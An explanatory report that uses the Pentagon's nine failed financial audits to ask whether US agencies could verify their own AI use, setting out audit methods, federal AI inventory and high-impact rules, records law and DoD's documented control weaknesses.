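# Can institutions that cannot audit their own spending verify how they use AI?

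## What an audit verifies, and why a failed one might matter for AI

A financial audit is an independent check on an organisation's accounts. Managers publish figures for what the organisation owns, owes and spends. Auditors look for the evidence behind those figures and give an opinion on whether readers can rely on them. Governments have begun to expect similar accounting for artificial intelligence (AI). Agencies are supposed to follow rules on how their staff may use it, keep a list of their AI uses, and report incidents. Few people have directly tested whether a large agency could back up its statements about its AI use with evidence, but one agency's long trouble with its financial accounts gives a reason to ask.

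That agency is the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. It spends more than $1 trillion a year and holds about 82 per cent of the federal government's physical assets, according to *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), testimony to Congress by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress. The duty of 24 major agencies to have their accounts audited every year stems from the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. DoD is the only one that has never received a clean opinion, meaning a finding that its financial statements are fairly presented. It had its first full audit in 2018 and failed for the ninth year running in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). Congress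 has ordered it to pass by the end of 2028. DoD also uses AI in its accounting, matching up financial records with tools from the data company Palantir and the AI developer xAI.

### From a list of trucks to an opinion

When an army unit's property list shows 40 trucks and feeds into the army's accounts, managers are in effect claiming that the 40 trucks exist, that the unit has no others, that the recorded values are right, that the trucks belong to the army, and that the accounts describe them properly. Auditors call such claims assertions. These categories come from *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on evidence in audits of listed companies. Federal auditors work under other standards but test much the same things. Existence and completeness need separate tests, because auditors check existence by going from the list to the trucks and completeness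 by going from the trucks to the list.

To test existence, the auditor picks, say, ten of the 40 lines on the list, finds each truck in the yard and compares the serial number on its data plate with the one on the list. The army calls this "book-to-floor" testing (Heflin, DeBenedetto and Scarlett, 2020, *Build readiness through auditing success*). A list can fail the test even if no one has stolen a truck. Reuters reported in July 2026 that army staff entering serial numbers by hand for vehicles under repair had sometimes typed the letter O instead of a zero. Each error created a record for a vehicle that did not exist, so the army appeared to own more vehicles than it did.

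To test whether the list is complete, the auditor starts in the yard ("floor-to-book"). She picks trucks she can see, copies down their data plates and looks for each one on the list. In the army's version, units learn 15 business days before a visit which listed items the auditors want to see, but the auditors choose the items for the completeness test on the spot. The unit then has five business days to produce the papers.

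Completeness is harder to check than existence, because a truck missing from the list leaves no line to follow up. An auditor testing existence can draw a fair sample from the 40 trucks on the list, but to test completeness she needs another set of items that includes whatever the list omits, and nobody can give her one. Counting the trucks in the yard works if they are all there. But some may be at a repair depot, on loan to another unit or behind a different gate, and on army visits the unit's own escorts take the auditors round. She can also check records that others made for other purposes, such as the manufacturer's delivery notes or the fuel depot's log, but she will find only trucks that appear in them. The search can still be worthwhile. According to Khan, DoD's components reported finding more than $16 billion of previously untracked assets and stock during audit work between 2019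 and 2023.

Payments raise the same difficulty. To draw conclusions about a whole from a sample, an auditor needs the complete population to sample from. For DoD's money, auditors call this the "universe of transactions". In 2025, DoD could not produce every transaction behind the totals on its financial statements, according to DoW OIG's *DoW Financial Statement Audit*, an explainer from the department's inspector general, the internal watchdog responsible for the audit. Without the full set, auditors who found no errors in a sample of a thousand payments could not conclude that the rest were also correct.

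The quality of the evidence matters as well as the amount. Under the PCAOB standard, a document from a knowledgeable outsider generally counts for more than one from inside the organisation, an original for more than a copy, and what the auditor observes directly for more than what she learns second-hand. Answers from staff are never enough by themselves, and collecting more records from an unreliable system does not make up for their poor quality.

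An audit ends with one of four opinions, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes. A clean opinion (formally "unmodified") means that the statements are fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means that they are fair apart from a named exception; for example, the truck list is sound except for the trailers. An adverse opinion means that the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the list is wrong. A disclaimer of opinion means that she gives no view, perhaps because receipts are missing or nobody could open half the yards.

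DoD's "failed" audits have all ended in disclaimers, meaning the auditors could not tell whether the figures were right. In Khan's account of the first audit, the department could not provide enough ordinary evidence, such as receipts, logs or digital records. A disclaimer does not show that the figures are wrong or that money was lost or misspent.

Even a clean opinion does not prove that the accounts are correct. They may still contain misstatements that are not material, meaning that they could not change what a reader decides or concludes. One lost truck would not be material in DoD's 2025 accounts, which covered $4.65 trillion of assets. Auditors offer reasonable assurance, which the Congressional Research Service says is not a guarantee because auditors examine only a fraction of the transactions and documents, and their procedures cannot rule out fraud. Under GAO's *Financial Audit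 Manual* (2026), the standard method book for federal audits, an auditor may rely on evidence that is "persuasive rather than conclusive", but not on weaker evidence.

### Counting the trucks or trusting the routine

Besides counting trucks, the auditor can test any routines the unit has for keeping its list accurate. For example, the unit might require a second signature to add or remove a truck, let only two clerks edit the file, and have each new commander check the serial numbers on taking over. Auditors call these routines internal controls, which include approvals, access limits, reconciliations and other checks that prevent or catch errors. To test them, the auditor might take 30 transfers from the past year and look for a signed receipt for each.

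Suppose six of the 30 have no receipt. She reports this in a Notice of Findings and Recommendations, which describes the deficiency so that managers can correct it. DoD received nearly 2,500 such notices in 2025. A deficiency, or several together, becomes a material weakness when it is serious enough that a major misstatement could go unnoticed. Six missing receipts in one unit would hardly qualify, but the same gap in every unit of the army might.

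In a controls-based audit, GAO's manual allows an auditor who has tested the controls and found that they work to do less substantive testing, meaning direct checks of items and documents. If the controls don't work, she has to check far more items herself. She also has less reason to trust the organisation's own records, since their reliability depends partly on those controls. The extra checking is a nuisance for a unit with 40 trucks, but a much larger task for a whole military service. The Marine Corps, which accounts for just over 1 per cent of DoD's total assets, won its first clean opinion, for the 2023 fiscal year, largely through substantive testing. Khan said this took more than 70 site visits and tests of about 26 million assets.

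The Marine Corps's auditors have given it a clean opinion every year since, but they still report seven material weaknesses. A clean opinion covers only the figures, and an organisation can get those right through a great deal of manual effort while the routines that produce them stay poor. Anyone using audit results to judge something other than money has to distinguish accurate figures from good routines.

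### The argument from money to AI

None of this testing touches AI use directly. Financial auditors do check whether an agency has obeyed certain laws, but GAO's manual limits the controls they test here to those over provisions with a direct effect on material amounts in the statements. A rule about which chatbot staff may use, or who has to review its output, would rarely meet that description. A failed financial audit can therefore bear on AI only by inference, and the inference has three steps:

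1. DoD's failed audits show that it lacks complete records, working controls and dependable systems.
2. Anyone who wants to verify how an agency uses AI needs complete records, working controls and dependable systems.
3. Therefore DoD, or any agency in the same condition, cannot verify how it uses AI.

The first step draws on findings about which systems the department runs and who can log in to them, as well as findings about money. According to DoW OIG, the department did not produce a complete and accurate list of its own financial management systems. DoW OIG gives a count of more than 426 financial systems and The Straits Times gives some 149 financial management systems, though the two may be counting different things. DoW OIG also reported that the department had too little control over who could get into these systems and over removing that access in time. Khan added that the department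 had no uniform and reliable process for staff who leave.

The truck list is a fair model for the second step. An AI inventory lists an agency's AI uses, with required facts about each, and an auditor could test it in both directions. To test existence, she would pick an entry and ask to see the system at work. To test completeness, she would start with what staff actually do at their computers and look for it on the list. A team that started pasting documents into a chatbot last month is the equivalent of the truck behind the other gate. A policy on AI use depends on controls, as the truck list does. If a senior official must approve each sensitive use, the auditor will want to see the approvals and know whether a use could have gone ahead without one.

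The completeness problem is clearest in incident reports. An AI incident, broadly, is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or in which somebody used it against the rules. If an agency reports no incidents this year, there may have been none, or people may have failed to notice them or pass them on. With an empty list, an auditor has no entry to start from.

The conclusion is only about verification. An agency might obey every AI rule it has and still be unable to show it, just as DoD's accounts might be correct despite its failed audits. A more cautious version of the argument would replace "cannot verify" with the claim that outsiders should give little credit to what such an agency reports about its AI until somebody independent has checked. This version is easier to defend, and it would still matter a good deal to a legislator who has only the agency's word to go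 on.

The obvious objection to the second step is that AI use may not need the kind of record-keeping at which DoD has failed, because computers can record it as it happens. When an employee sends a request to an AI system over a network, the software that handles it can store the time, the user's account, the question and the answer, so no clerk has to copy anything out afterwards. DoD's accounts, by contrast, rely partly on systems that run on 50-year-old code, and a mistyped serial number can add a truck to the books. If the logs of AI use were complete, an auditor would start with a full population of records to test, which DoD's financial auditors still lack.

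The auditor might be able to test the whole log instead of a sample. The PCAOB standard allows for testing every item if the procedure can be automated, and a log is well suited to that. When an outside company runs the AI system, it may also keep its own logs, which would give the auditor a second source that the agency did not create. If this is right, DoD could keep failing its financial audits for years and still give a good account of how it uses AI.

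## What agencies must record and report about their AI use

Software can log every request an employee sends to an AI system, but somebody has to turn the log on, keep it and let others read it. US rules leave much of this up to the agencies. Civilian agencies must list most of their AI uses and document how they manage the riskiest ones. DoD is exempt from the list and must document its riskiest uses in only some of its systems. None of the main orders, laws and memoranda on government AI requires any agency to report an AI incident.

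### The list of uses

The duty to keep an AI inventory began with Executive Order 13960, which President Donald Trump signed in December 2020. A later president could withdraw the order, but Congress wrote a similar duty into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, sets the detailed rules. It issued the current ones in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum cited as M-25-21.

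Every agency except DoD and the intelligence agencies must inventory its AI uses at least once a year, send the inventory to OMB and post a public version. For the latest completed round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set deadlines of 22 December 2025 for the submission and 28 January 2026 for the public version. The trade news site FedScoop put that round's total at about 3,600 uses, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before.

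Each entry describes a "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Sorting incoming benefit claims might be one use case, whether three people do it or 3,000. The agency records the use case's name, its stage (in development, on trial, in operation or retired), the problem it addresses, its outputs, its supplier and whether it involves personal information. The entry has no field for how many staff use the system or how often.

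Some of the rules would help an auditor. An agency must keep a retired AI use on its list for one more year, labeled as retired, so an auditor can compare two years' lists and ask about any entry that disappeared without that label. Agencies should include a use when in doubt. They may leave an entry off the public list if the law protects the information, but not to hide waste or lawbreaking or to avoid embarrassment.

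Completeness is harder to test, partly because OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses in bulk, including drafting documents, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings and writing computer code. An agency certifies once that it uses AI for such a purpose, however many offices do so. OMB reasons that separate entries for every commercial tool would be impractical, and it is surely right, because a list with a line for each employee's writing assistant would be useless. But a team that started pasting documents into a chatbot last month may now be covered only by the agency's single certification, which would be just as accurate if the team had never started.

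The bulk option does not cover high-impact uses, which have their own rules, so someone has to notice when an ordinary tool is put to a high-impact use. Summarising a report is on the list of 20, but summarising an asylum seeker's file may not qualify if the official who decides the case relies on the summary. GAO found incomplete entries even in the early inventories, when the government reported far fewer than 3,600 uses.

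Agencies also leave out AI in national security systems, meaning government computer systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. Most basic and applied research is exempt too, unless it aims to develop a tool for the agency or involves AI that already influences decisions about individuals.

### High-impact uses and the ways around the rules

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety, or access to housing or credit. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 kinds of work, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, judging applications for federal loans and hiring federal staff.

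Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The official who accepts the risk signs the assessment. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal, and invite feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. They must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

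Just as the auditor looked for signed receipts for 30 truck transfers, she could pick 30 high-impact systems and ask for their signed assessments. But most of the evidence stays inside the agency. The impact assessment needs an independent review, but the reviewer works for the same agency and only has to have stayed out of the system's development. OMB can ask to see how an agency has carried out the practices. In the inventory, the agency answers nine questions about each high-impact use in full operation, such as whether it has tested the system and whether operators get enough training. It answers one in its own words and the other eight by choosing from a menu. A "yes" from the menu is only a claim by managers until somebody asks for the document that supports it.

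Whether any of these records exist depends on how the agency classifies the AI use. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Hiring and pre-employment screening are on OMB's list of 15 uses presumed to be high-impact, but the two positions are compatible because the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision. To check the classification, an auditor would need to know how much weight a recruiter gave to the AI's score, which the recruiter may never have recorded.

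An official who decides that a use on the list of 15 does not fit the definition must explain the decision in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for its AI. The agency must then publish a summary. For other uses, the yes-or-no field in the inventory may be the only record of the decision. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration called for better classifications and an AI governance board at the agency.

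Pilots are exempt from the high-impact rules if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. M-25-21 sets no numerical limit on a pilot's users or duration. The agency must keep a central record of the certifications, so an auditor could at least look for pilots that have run for years.

A Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more required practices for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it each year and publish a summary with the reasons. If the use itself is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that the public disclosure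 was new in 2025 and that OMB had dropped some uses from the earlier high-impact list. Of all the duties on civilian agencies, reporting waivers comes closest to good accounting, because each exception has a named decision-maker, a reason, a deadline and a reader outside the agency.

Everyday use by staff gets far less attention. M-25-21 called on agencies to write a policy by the end of 2025 on acceptable use of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Agencies decide what the policy says, and M-25-21 does not require them to record whether employees follow it. Each agency must also publish a plan for complying with M-25-21 every two years until 2036, but a plan describes only what the agency intends to do. GAO found that, as of January 2026, the central guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust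 in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) added rules, but these concern the neutrality of the language models that agencies buy.

### When a prompt becomes a federal record

Even if no AI rule requires an agency to keep what its staff type into a chatbot, the older Federal Records Act might. It requires agencies, including DoD, to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions and essential transactions. In August, the National Archives, which supervises that duty, issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, an answer or an audit trail counts as one depends on what happens to it afterwards, for example whether officials rely on it in a decision, circulate it or put it into an agency system.

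An analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise a 200-page report, reads the answer and closes the window has probably created no record. If she sends the summary to colleagues who act on it, she may well have created one. Even then, the National Archives allows agencies to treat some AI materials as "transitory", which they can destroy when no longer needed, or as "intermediary", which they can destroy once the next document in the chain exists. An agency could lawfully delete an AI-written draft as soon as the final version was ready. Somebody checking a year later whether the analyst had followed the chatbot policy might find a finished memo and no sign that she had used AI.

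The guidance covers only records law, so an agency can keep its logs longer, but an employee's use of AI does not by itself require it to.

### DoD's separate rules

DoD's exemption from the inventory covers the whole department, including office software and hospitals as well as weapons. A separate exemption covers national security systems at any agency. DoD's AI outside those systems is therefore left out of the inventory but is still subject to the high-impact rules. For example, a military hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients on an ordinary medical system must test it and write an impact assessment. DoD must also report its waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them, because OMB's 2025 guidance excuses only the intelligence agencies, some of which are part of DoD.

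DoD's Chief AI Officer must keep a central record of high-impact uses, so the department should have at least that partial list. But DoD does not have to send an inventory to OMB or publish one. An outsider who read its published waivers would have no list of systems to compare them with, and could not tell whether a system without a waiver complied with the rules or had been overlooked.

For national security systems, M-25-21 refers agencies to other policies, including DoD's approach to "responsible AI". That approach grew out of five ethical principles the department adopted in 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The traceability principle calls for "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation, but the principles don't specify what form the documents should take, when they are due or who should read them.

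Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is more demanding. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. Each review should leave a signed decision. Which weapons need review depends on the definition, and Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapon" has no agreed meaning even as the department hurries to put AI into its weapons.

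Through its annual defence authorization acts, Congress requires DoD to report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and fields. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires DoD to notify the defence committees when it waives the directive, and to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. None of these requirements creates a general list of AI uses.

The fiscal 2027 act could change that, but it was still a bill in mid-October 2026. The full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, which summarizes the separate bill that funds the department, cites the act by its bill number, S. 4784.

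DoD's January 2026 AI strategy is mainly about speed. It calls for an "AI-first" force, monthly progress reports from the leaders of flagship projects, and a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. Anyone testing whether DoD followed its own policies would need a list of what the board had waived. Some work does have detailed procedures, such as the guidance on AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Civilian agencies can report AI-assisted coding in bulk.

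The rules for national security systems changed in June 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework requiring national security agencies to inventory their high-impact AI uses each year, DoD's closest equivalent to the civilian list. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum outdated and a burden on AI adoption. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum expresses support for civil liberties without meaningfully protecting them.

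NSPM-11 orders a replacement. It gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a policy for AI in these systems "including implementation and reporting requirements", as consistent with the civilian rules as is appropriate. DoD had the same deadline to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether either document has been issued. The new policy could restore an inventory for DoD's most sensitive systems, or require much less. Meanwhile, commanders and agency heads are accountable for lawful use, but NSPM-11 does not specify what records they must keep to show that their use is lawful.

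The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* also sets cybersecurity requirements for these systems that are at least as strict as those for other federal systems. These requirements concern the security of the system, but an employee can still break an AI policy on a secure system.

### No duty to report AI incidents

M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI for adverse effects, including breaches of privacy and civil rights law, and to mitigate any they find. But agencies have no duty to report these effects to anyone outside the agency. The inventory form has a field for whether the agency has a process for detecting such effects, but none for what the process has found.

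Suppose a benefits agency's system wrongly rejects 500 claims. The agency should notice, correct the errors, hear appeals and perhaps switch the system off. Its next inventory might then list the system as retired, the same way it would list one that the agency had replaced. If the failure also exposed personal data or involved a hacker, separate privacy or cybersecurity rules might require a report, but those rules would treat the failure as a data breach or an attack.

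NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from degraded performance, data loss or data spillage in AI systems, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. A reporting rule could use this definition, but the memorandum never uses the term outside its list of definitions. The definition also does not clearly cover an officer who uses a working system for a forbidden purpose, or a system that performs as designed and still harms someone.

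NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex and the new policy on national security systems, and either could contain a duty to report that the public cannot see. The public rules let each civilian agency decide what counts as an AI incident and whether to report it outside the agency.

The table compares the duties. An agency's inspector general can look into any of these duties from the inside, so the last column lists only outsiders.

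| Duty | Who is bound | Who or what is exempt | Record it should produce | Who outside the agency may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an AI inventory (Executive Order 13960, Advancing American AI Act, M-25-21) | Civilian agencies | DoD; intelligence agencies; national security systems; most research | Yearly list for OMB, with a public version | OMB, GAO; the public for published entries |
| Manage high-impact AI (M-25-21) | Civilian agencies and DoD | Intelligence agencies; national security systems; certified pilots | Test results, signed impact assessments, monitoring records | OMB, GAO |
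| Report waivers of those practices (M-25-21) | Civilian agencies and DoD | Intelligence agencies; national security systems | Report to OMB within 30 days, public summary | OMB, GAO, the public |
| Publish a compliance plan (M-25-21) | Agencies that use or expect to use AI, including DoD | National security systems | Public plan every two years until 2036 | OMB, GAO, the public |
| Set a policy on generative AI (M-25-21) | Civilian agencies and DoD | National security systems | The policy itself, with no required proof that staff follow it | GAO |
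| Preserve federal records (Federal Records Act) | All agencies, including DoD | Prompts and answers that do not qualify as records | Documents kept until an approved schedule allows disposal | National Archives, GAO |
| Review autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) | DoD | Weapons outside the directive's review rules; weapons with a waiver | Senior officials' approvals, reports and waiver notices to Congress | Congress, GAO |
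| Govern AI in national security systems (NSPM-11) | DoD, intelligence agencies and others with such systems | For the new policy to settle | For the new policy to settle; it was due by 3 September 2026 | For the new policy to settle |
| Report AI incidents | Nobody, under the public rules | Not applicable | None | Nobody has a report to check |

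## Nine years of failed Pentagon audits

DoD does not have to publish a list of its AI uses, so outsiders have no list to test. But independent auditors have examined its accounts every year since 2018 and recorded in detail what kept them from giving an opinion. Some of the obstacles concern only money, such as the estimated cost of cleaning up polluted land. Others, such as weak control over who can change a record, would make it harder to check the department's statements on any subject, including AI.

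According to Khan, a 1994 law required the Pentagon to submit audited statements starting with the 1996 fiscal year, and a later act gave it until September 2017 to get its accounts ready. The first full audit covered fiscal 2018, which ended on 30 September 2018.

### Who does the audits and what they test

The department's inspector general, as "group auditor", issues the opinion on DoD as a whole. Private accounting firms audit the large units, such as the army and the air force, and issue an opinion on each. The inspector general's office helps choose the firms, monitors them, and tests the balances of units that no firm audits. More than 1,600 auditors worked on the fiscal 2025 audit, according to DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026).

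In fiscal 2027 a private firm will also take over the department-wide audit. Vincent (2026), in *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*, reported that Jules Hurst, DoD's chief financial officer, called 2026 the last year the inspector general would oversee the audit. But the inspector general's office (DoW OIG) says it will hire the firm and continue to oversee the work. In that case, the firm would answer to the inspector general rather than to the managers whose accounts it audits.

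In three reports each year, the auditors give their opinion on the financial statements (or disclaim one), describe the weaknesses they found in internal controls, and list breaches of laws and contracts. They give no overall opinion on whether the controls work, so they may have missed other weaknesses. Up to 2025, though, they spent much of their effort testing controls to see how far they could rely on them. The notices of finding from those years therefore contain a good deal of information about how the department keeps its records, as well as whether its totals are right.

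### Nine disclaimers

The table shows the first and the latest three of the nine department-wide audits. The inspector general's office counts the notices some months after each audit, and its figures for 2025 came out in May 2026.

| Fiscal year | Department-wide opinion | Department-wide material weaknesses | Notices of finding | Units with clean opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Disclaimer | 20 | 2,595 | 6 of 24 (Khan) |
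| 2024 | Disclaimer | 28 | 2,912 | 11 (Khan) |
| 2025 | Disclaimer | 26 | 2,485 | 11 of 28 (Khan); 11 of 22 (DoW OIG) |
| 2026 | Disclaimer | 14 | – | 14 of 25 (The Straits Times) |

The number of material weaknesses rose from 20 to 28 before it began to fall. Auditors who return every year see more of a department that nobody had fully audited before, so the rise need not mean that the records got worse. The fall to 26 in 2025 involved little repair. DoD closed one weakness, on accounts used for foreign military sales and security assistance, by documenting that these accounts did not belong in its statements. The auditors merged the other, on opening balances, into the weaknesses for particular accounts. The drop from 26 to 14 came in the year DoD changed its audit method, so it does not show that the department repaired twelve weaknesses.

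The raw counts of notices and material weaknesses in DoW OIG's summary are safer to use than its percentages. The office counted 2,485 notices in 2025, 427 fewer than in 2024. That is a fall of just under 15 per cent, but the summary reports 17.7 per cent. The higher figure matches the counts only if one leaves out 89 notices that the office neither wrote nor supervised, a kind it counted in 2025 but not in earlier years. The auditors also reported 121 material weaknesses in individual units, 21 fewer than the year before. That is a fall of nearly 15 per cent, but the summary reports 13.9 per cent.

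Sources differ on the number of units. DoW OIG includes only the 22 unclassified ones, of which 11 had clean opinions in 2025, one had a qualified opinion and nine had disclaimers. The last, the Navy Working Capital Fund, had no opinion because it was halfway through a two-year audit. (A working capital fund runs like a business, selling parts, repairs or transport to the rest of the department.) Khan counts 28 units, with 11 disclaimers. The two extra disclaimers went to the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Auditors do examine these two agencies, but their reports are classified, so the public cannot read what they found.

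The number of clean audit opinions within DoD has grown slowly. DoD had six in 2018 and expected seven in 2019, according to its *DOD Completes Second Annual Department-Wide Audit; Demonstrates Progress*. In 2023 it still had seven, with three results pending, according to Deccan Herald's *Pentagon fails its financial audit for the sixth straight year*. The number rose to 11 in 2024 and was unchanged in 2025.

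The result for fiscal 2026 came out on 16 November. Hurst told Reuters that 14 of 25 units had passed, and that these held 56 per cent of the department's assets and 86 per cent of its liabilities. It would be the first time that clean opinions covered most of the assets. But the department's release, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), included opinions that it did not expect until January and February 2027. It also put the share of liabilities at over 90 per cent. A DoD news story two days later, quoted in Semblen's *Report Shows Progress Toward DOW 2028 'Clean Audit' Goal* (2026), referred to 11 clean opinions "already achieved", so some of the 14 were probably still forecasts.

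The share of assets also makes the result look better than it is. The unit that took it past half was the Medicare-Eligible Retiree Health Care Fund, which pays for retired service members' medical care and has no equipment to count. In fiscal 2025 the units with disclaimers held at least 43 per cent of DoD's assets but at least 64 per cent of its budgetary resources (the money it may spend), according to the audit report that the Department of War (2025) printed with its accounts. Those units included the general funds of the army, navy and air force, which pay for the services' daily operations and so matter more than a retirement fund to the question of how staff use AI. None of the three is among the units for which DoD said it expected better opinions in February.

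### Spare parts that never reached the books

DoW OIG sorts the 26 weaknesses of fiscal 2025 into ten on management and assets, six on information technology and ten on accounting.

The clearest failure on assets involves the F-35, a fighter jet that the US services buy together with allied countries. DoD left the programme's Global Spares Pool of parts and equipment out of its financial statements. The auditors could tell that the total for assets was materially wrong, but not by how much, because the department had no reliable data on whether the parts existed, whether the record of them was complete, or what they were worth. DoW OIG gives their estimated value as "undetermined".

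This kind of omission defeats both tests that an auditor would run on a list of trucks. She cannot trace entries from the list to the warehouse, because the accounts have no entries for these parts. She can pick up a part in the warehouse, but she already knows it is missing from the accounts, and without a reliable record of the whole pool she cannot tell what share of it she has seen.

In the same audit, the auditors found another misstatement, which they put at $18.9 billion. Congress gives DoD money to build up the forces of partner countries, and DoD moved some of it into a trust fund for later purchases. The department recorded this money as spent when it entered the fund, but should have waited until it was used to buy something. The auditors could measure this error because they had the transactions and could work out the correct entries, whereas for the F-35 parts they had no entries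 to correct.

Auditors probably noticed the gap because a fleet of fighter jets obviously needs spare parts. Most omissions would be harder to notice, such as one office's chatbot missing from a list of AI uses.

DoD also has trouble accounting for property that it owns but gives to contractors for their work, such as materials for a repair. Like the F-35 parts, some of this property is missing from the accounts, and DoW OIG cannot give a separate value for it. To test it, an auditor needs access to the contractors' sites and has to compare DoD's records of what it handed over with the companies' records of what they hold. If nobody recorded the handover, the auditor is relying on a company to report property that the government has no record of owning.

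Most of the other asset weaknesses involve items that are recorded but badly described. DoD must use official property systems to track each item from purchase to disposal, but auditors found that these systems often lacked the controls to record an item's location, condition and value. An auditor who cannot find an item at its recorded location does not know whether it is missing, was moved or never existed. DoW OIG estimates the affected accounts at $155.4 billion for inventory and stockpiles and $231 billion for operating supplies such as spare parts, ammunition and fuel.

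Three weaknesses concern management. The department has not consistently made sure that its units' figures are complete and accurate. The units lacked strong controls over their own data, and so did the "service organisations" that do work for the rest of DoD. One of these, the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, handles accounting for many units. An army auditor may find the army's own paperwork in order and still be unable to rely on the figures, because another organisation processed them.

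### Systems that cannot vouch for their own records

Counts of the department's major financial management systems range from 149 in The Straits Times to 297 in DoW OIG's summary and more than 426 on the inspector general's website. Counts of the most important systems also differ. A senior finance official told Vincent that 70 critical systems hold most of the department's financial data, while The Straits Times reported that officials drew on 61 core systems for the 2026 audit. Nobody can settle the number from the department's own list, because it was incomplete in 2025.

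Auditors issued 984 notices about information technology in fiscal 2025, nearly 40 per cent of the total. Of these, 916 concerned five sorts of control:

- access controls, which limit who can get into a system and what they can do there;
- segregation of duties, which stops one person from, say, both adding a supplier and approving payments to it;
- configuration management, the approval and tracking of changes to the software;
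- interface controls, which check that data passes intact from one system to another;
- security management, the wider work of finding and dealing with risks to the system.

The weakness in access controls was the most widespread. The army, navy, air force, Defense Logistics Agency and DoD's smaller units all contributed significantly to it.

These weaknesses obstruct an auditor less obviously than a missing part does. Suppose the system prints a list of 40 trucks, with dates and signatures. If too many people can edit the list and changes can't be traced to whoever made them, the auditor can trust it only as far as she trusts everyone with access to be careful and honest. She has to check the trucks and paper receipts instead, and do the same for every system with this fault.

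Weak interfaces add to the problem because the figures in the department's statements pass through several systems. If a supply system sends records of 10,000 purchases to a ledger and the ledger receives only 9,940, an auditor who tests each system separately may find nothing wrong. She would find the 60 missing records only by comparing the two.

DoD plans to retire 39 systems by the end of fiscal 2027 and at least 13 later, which would leave 245. It has also made some progress on controlling access. In 2025 it began using its department-wide system for managing identities and logins on more than 30 systems, about a tenth of the 297 that DoW OIG counted, and told the Defense Logistics Agency to adopt it instead of building another.

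### Accounts without a full list of payments

The Pentagon's most basic accounting weakness is that it lacks a complete list of transactions for auditors to sample. Suppose the statements show $10 billion of spending by one unit, but the payments the unit can list add up to $9.6 billion. The other $400 million may be ordinary payments that a system failed to pass on, or payments that somebody wanted to hide from the auditor.

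Accounting adjustments also make DoD's spending harder to trace. Many are routine entries, made at the end of each period to put costs in the right place and correct earlier mistakes. In DoW OIG's example, a homeowner who pays for a year's insurance in January should count only a twelfth of it as a cost of that month. The weakness is in adjustments that lack documents showing why they were needed. In discussing this weakness, DoW OIG reports that the department's adjustments came to more than $859 billion in the last two quarters of fiscal 2025. That sum measures changes to the books, not money lost or misspent. It suggests how often an auditor following a payment from invoice to final statement might find a figure that no longer matches the invoice, with nobody able to explain the change.

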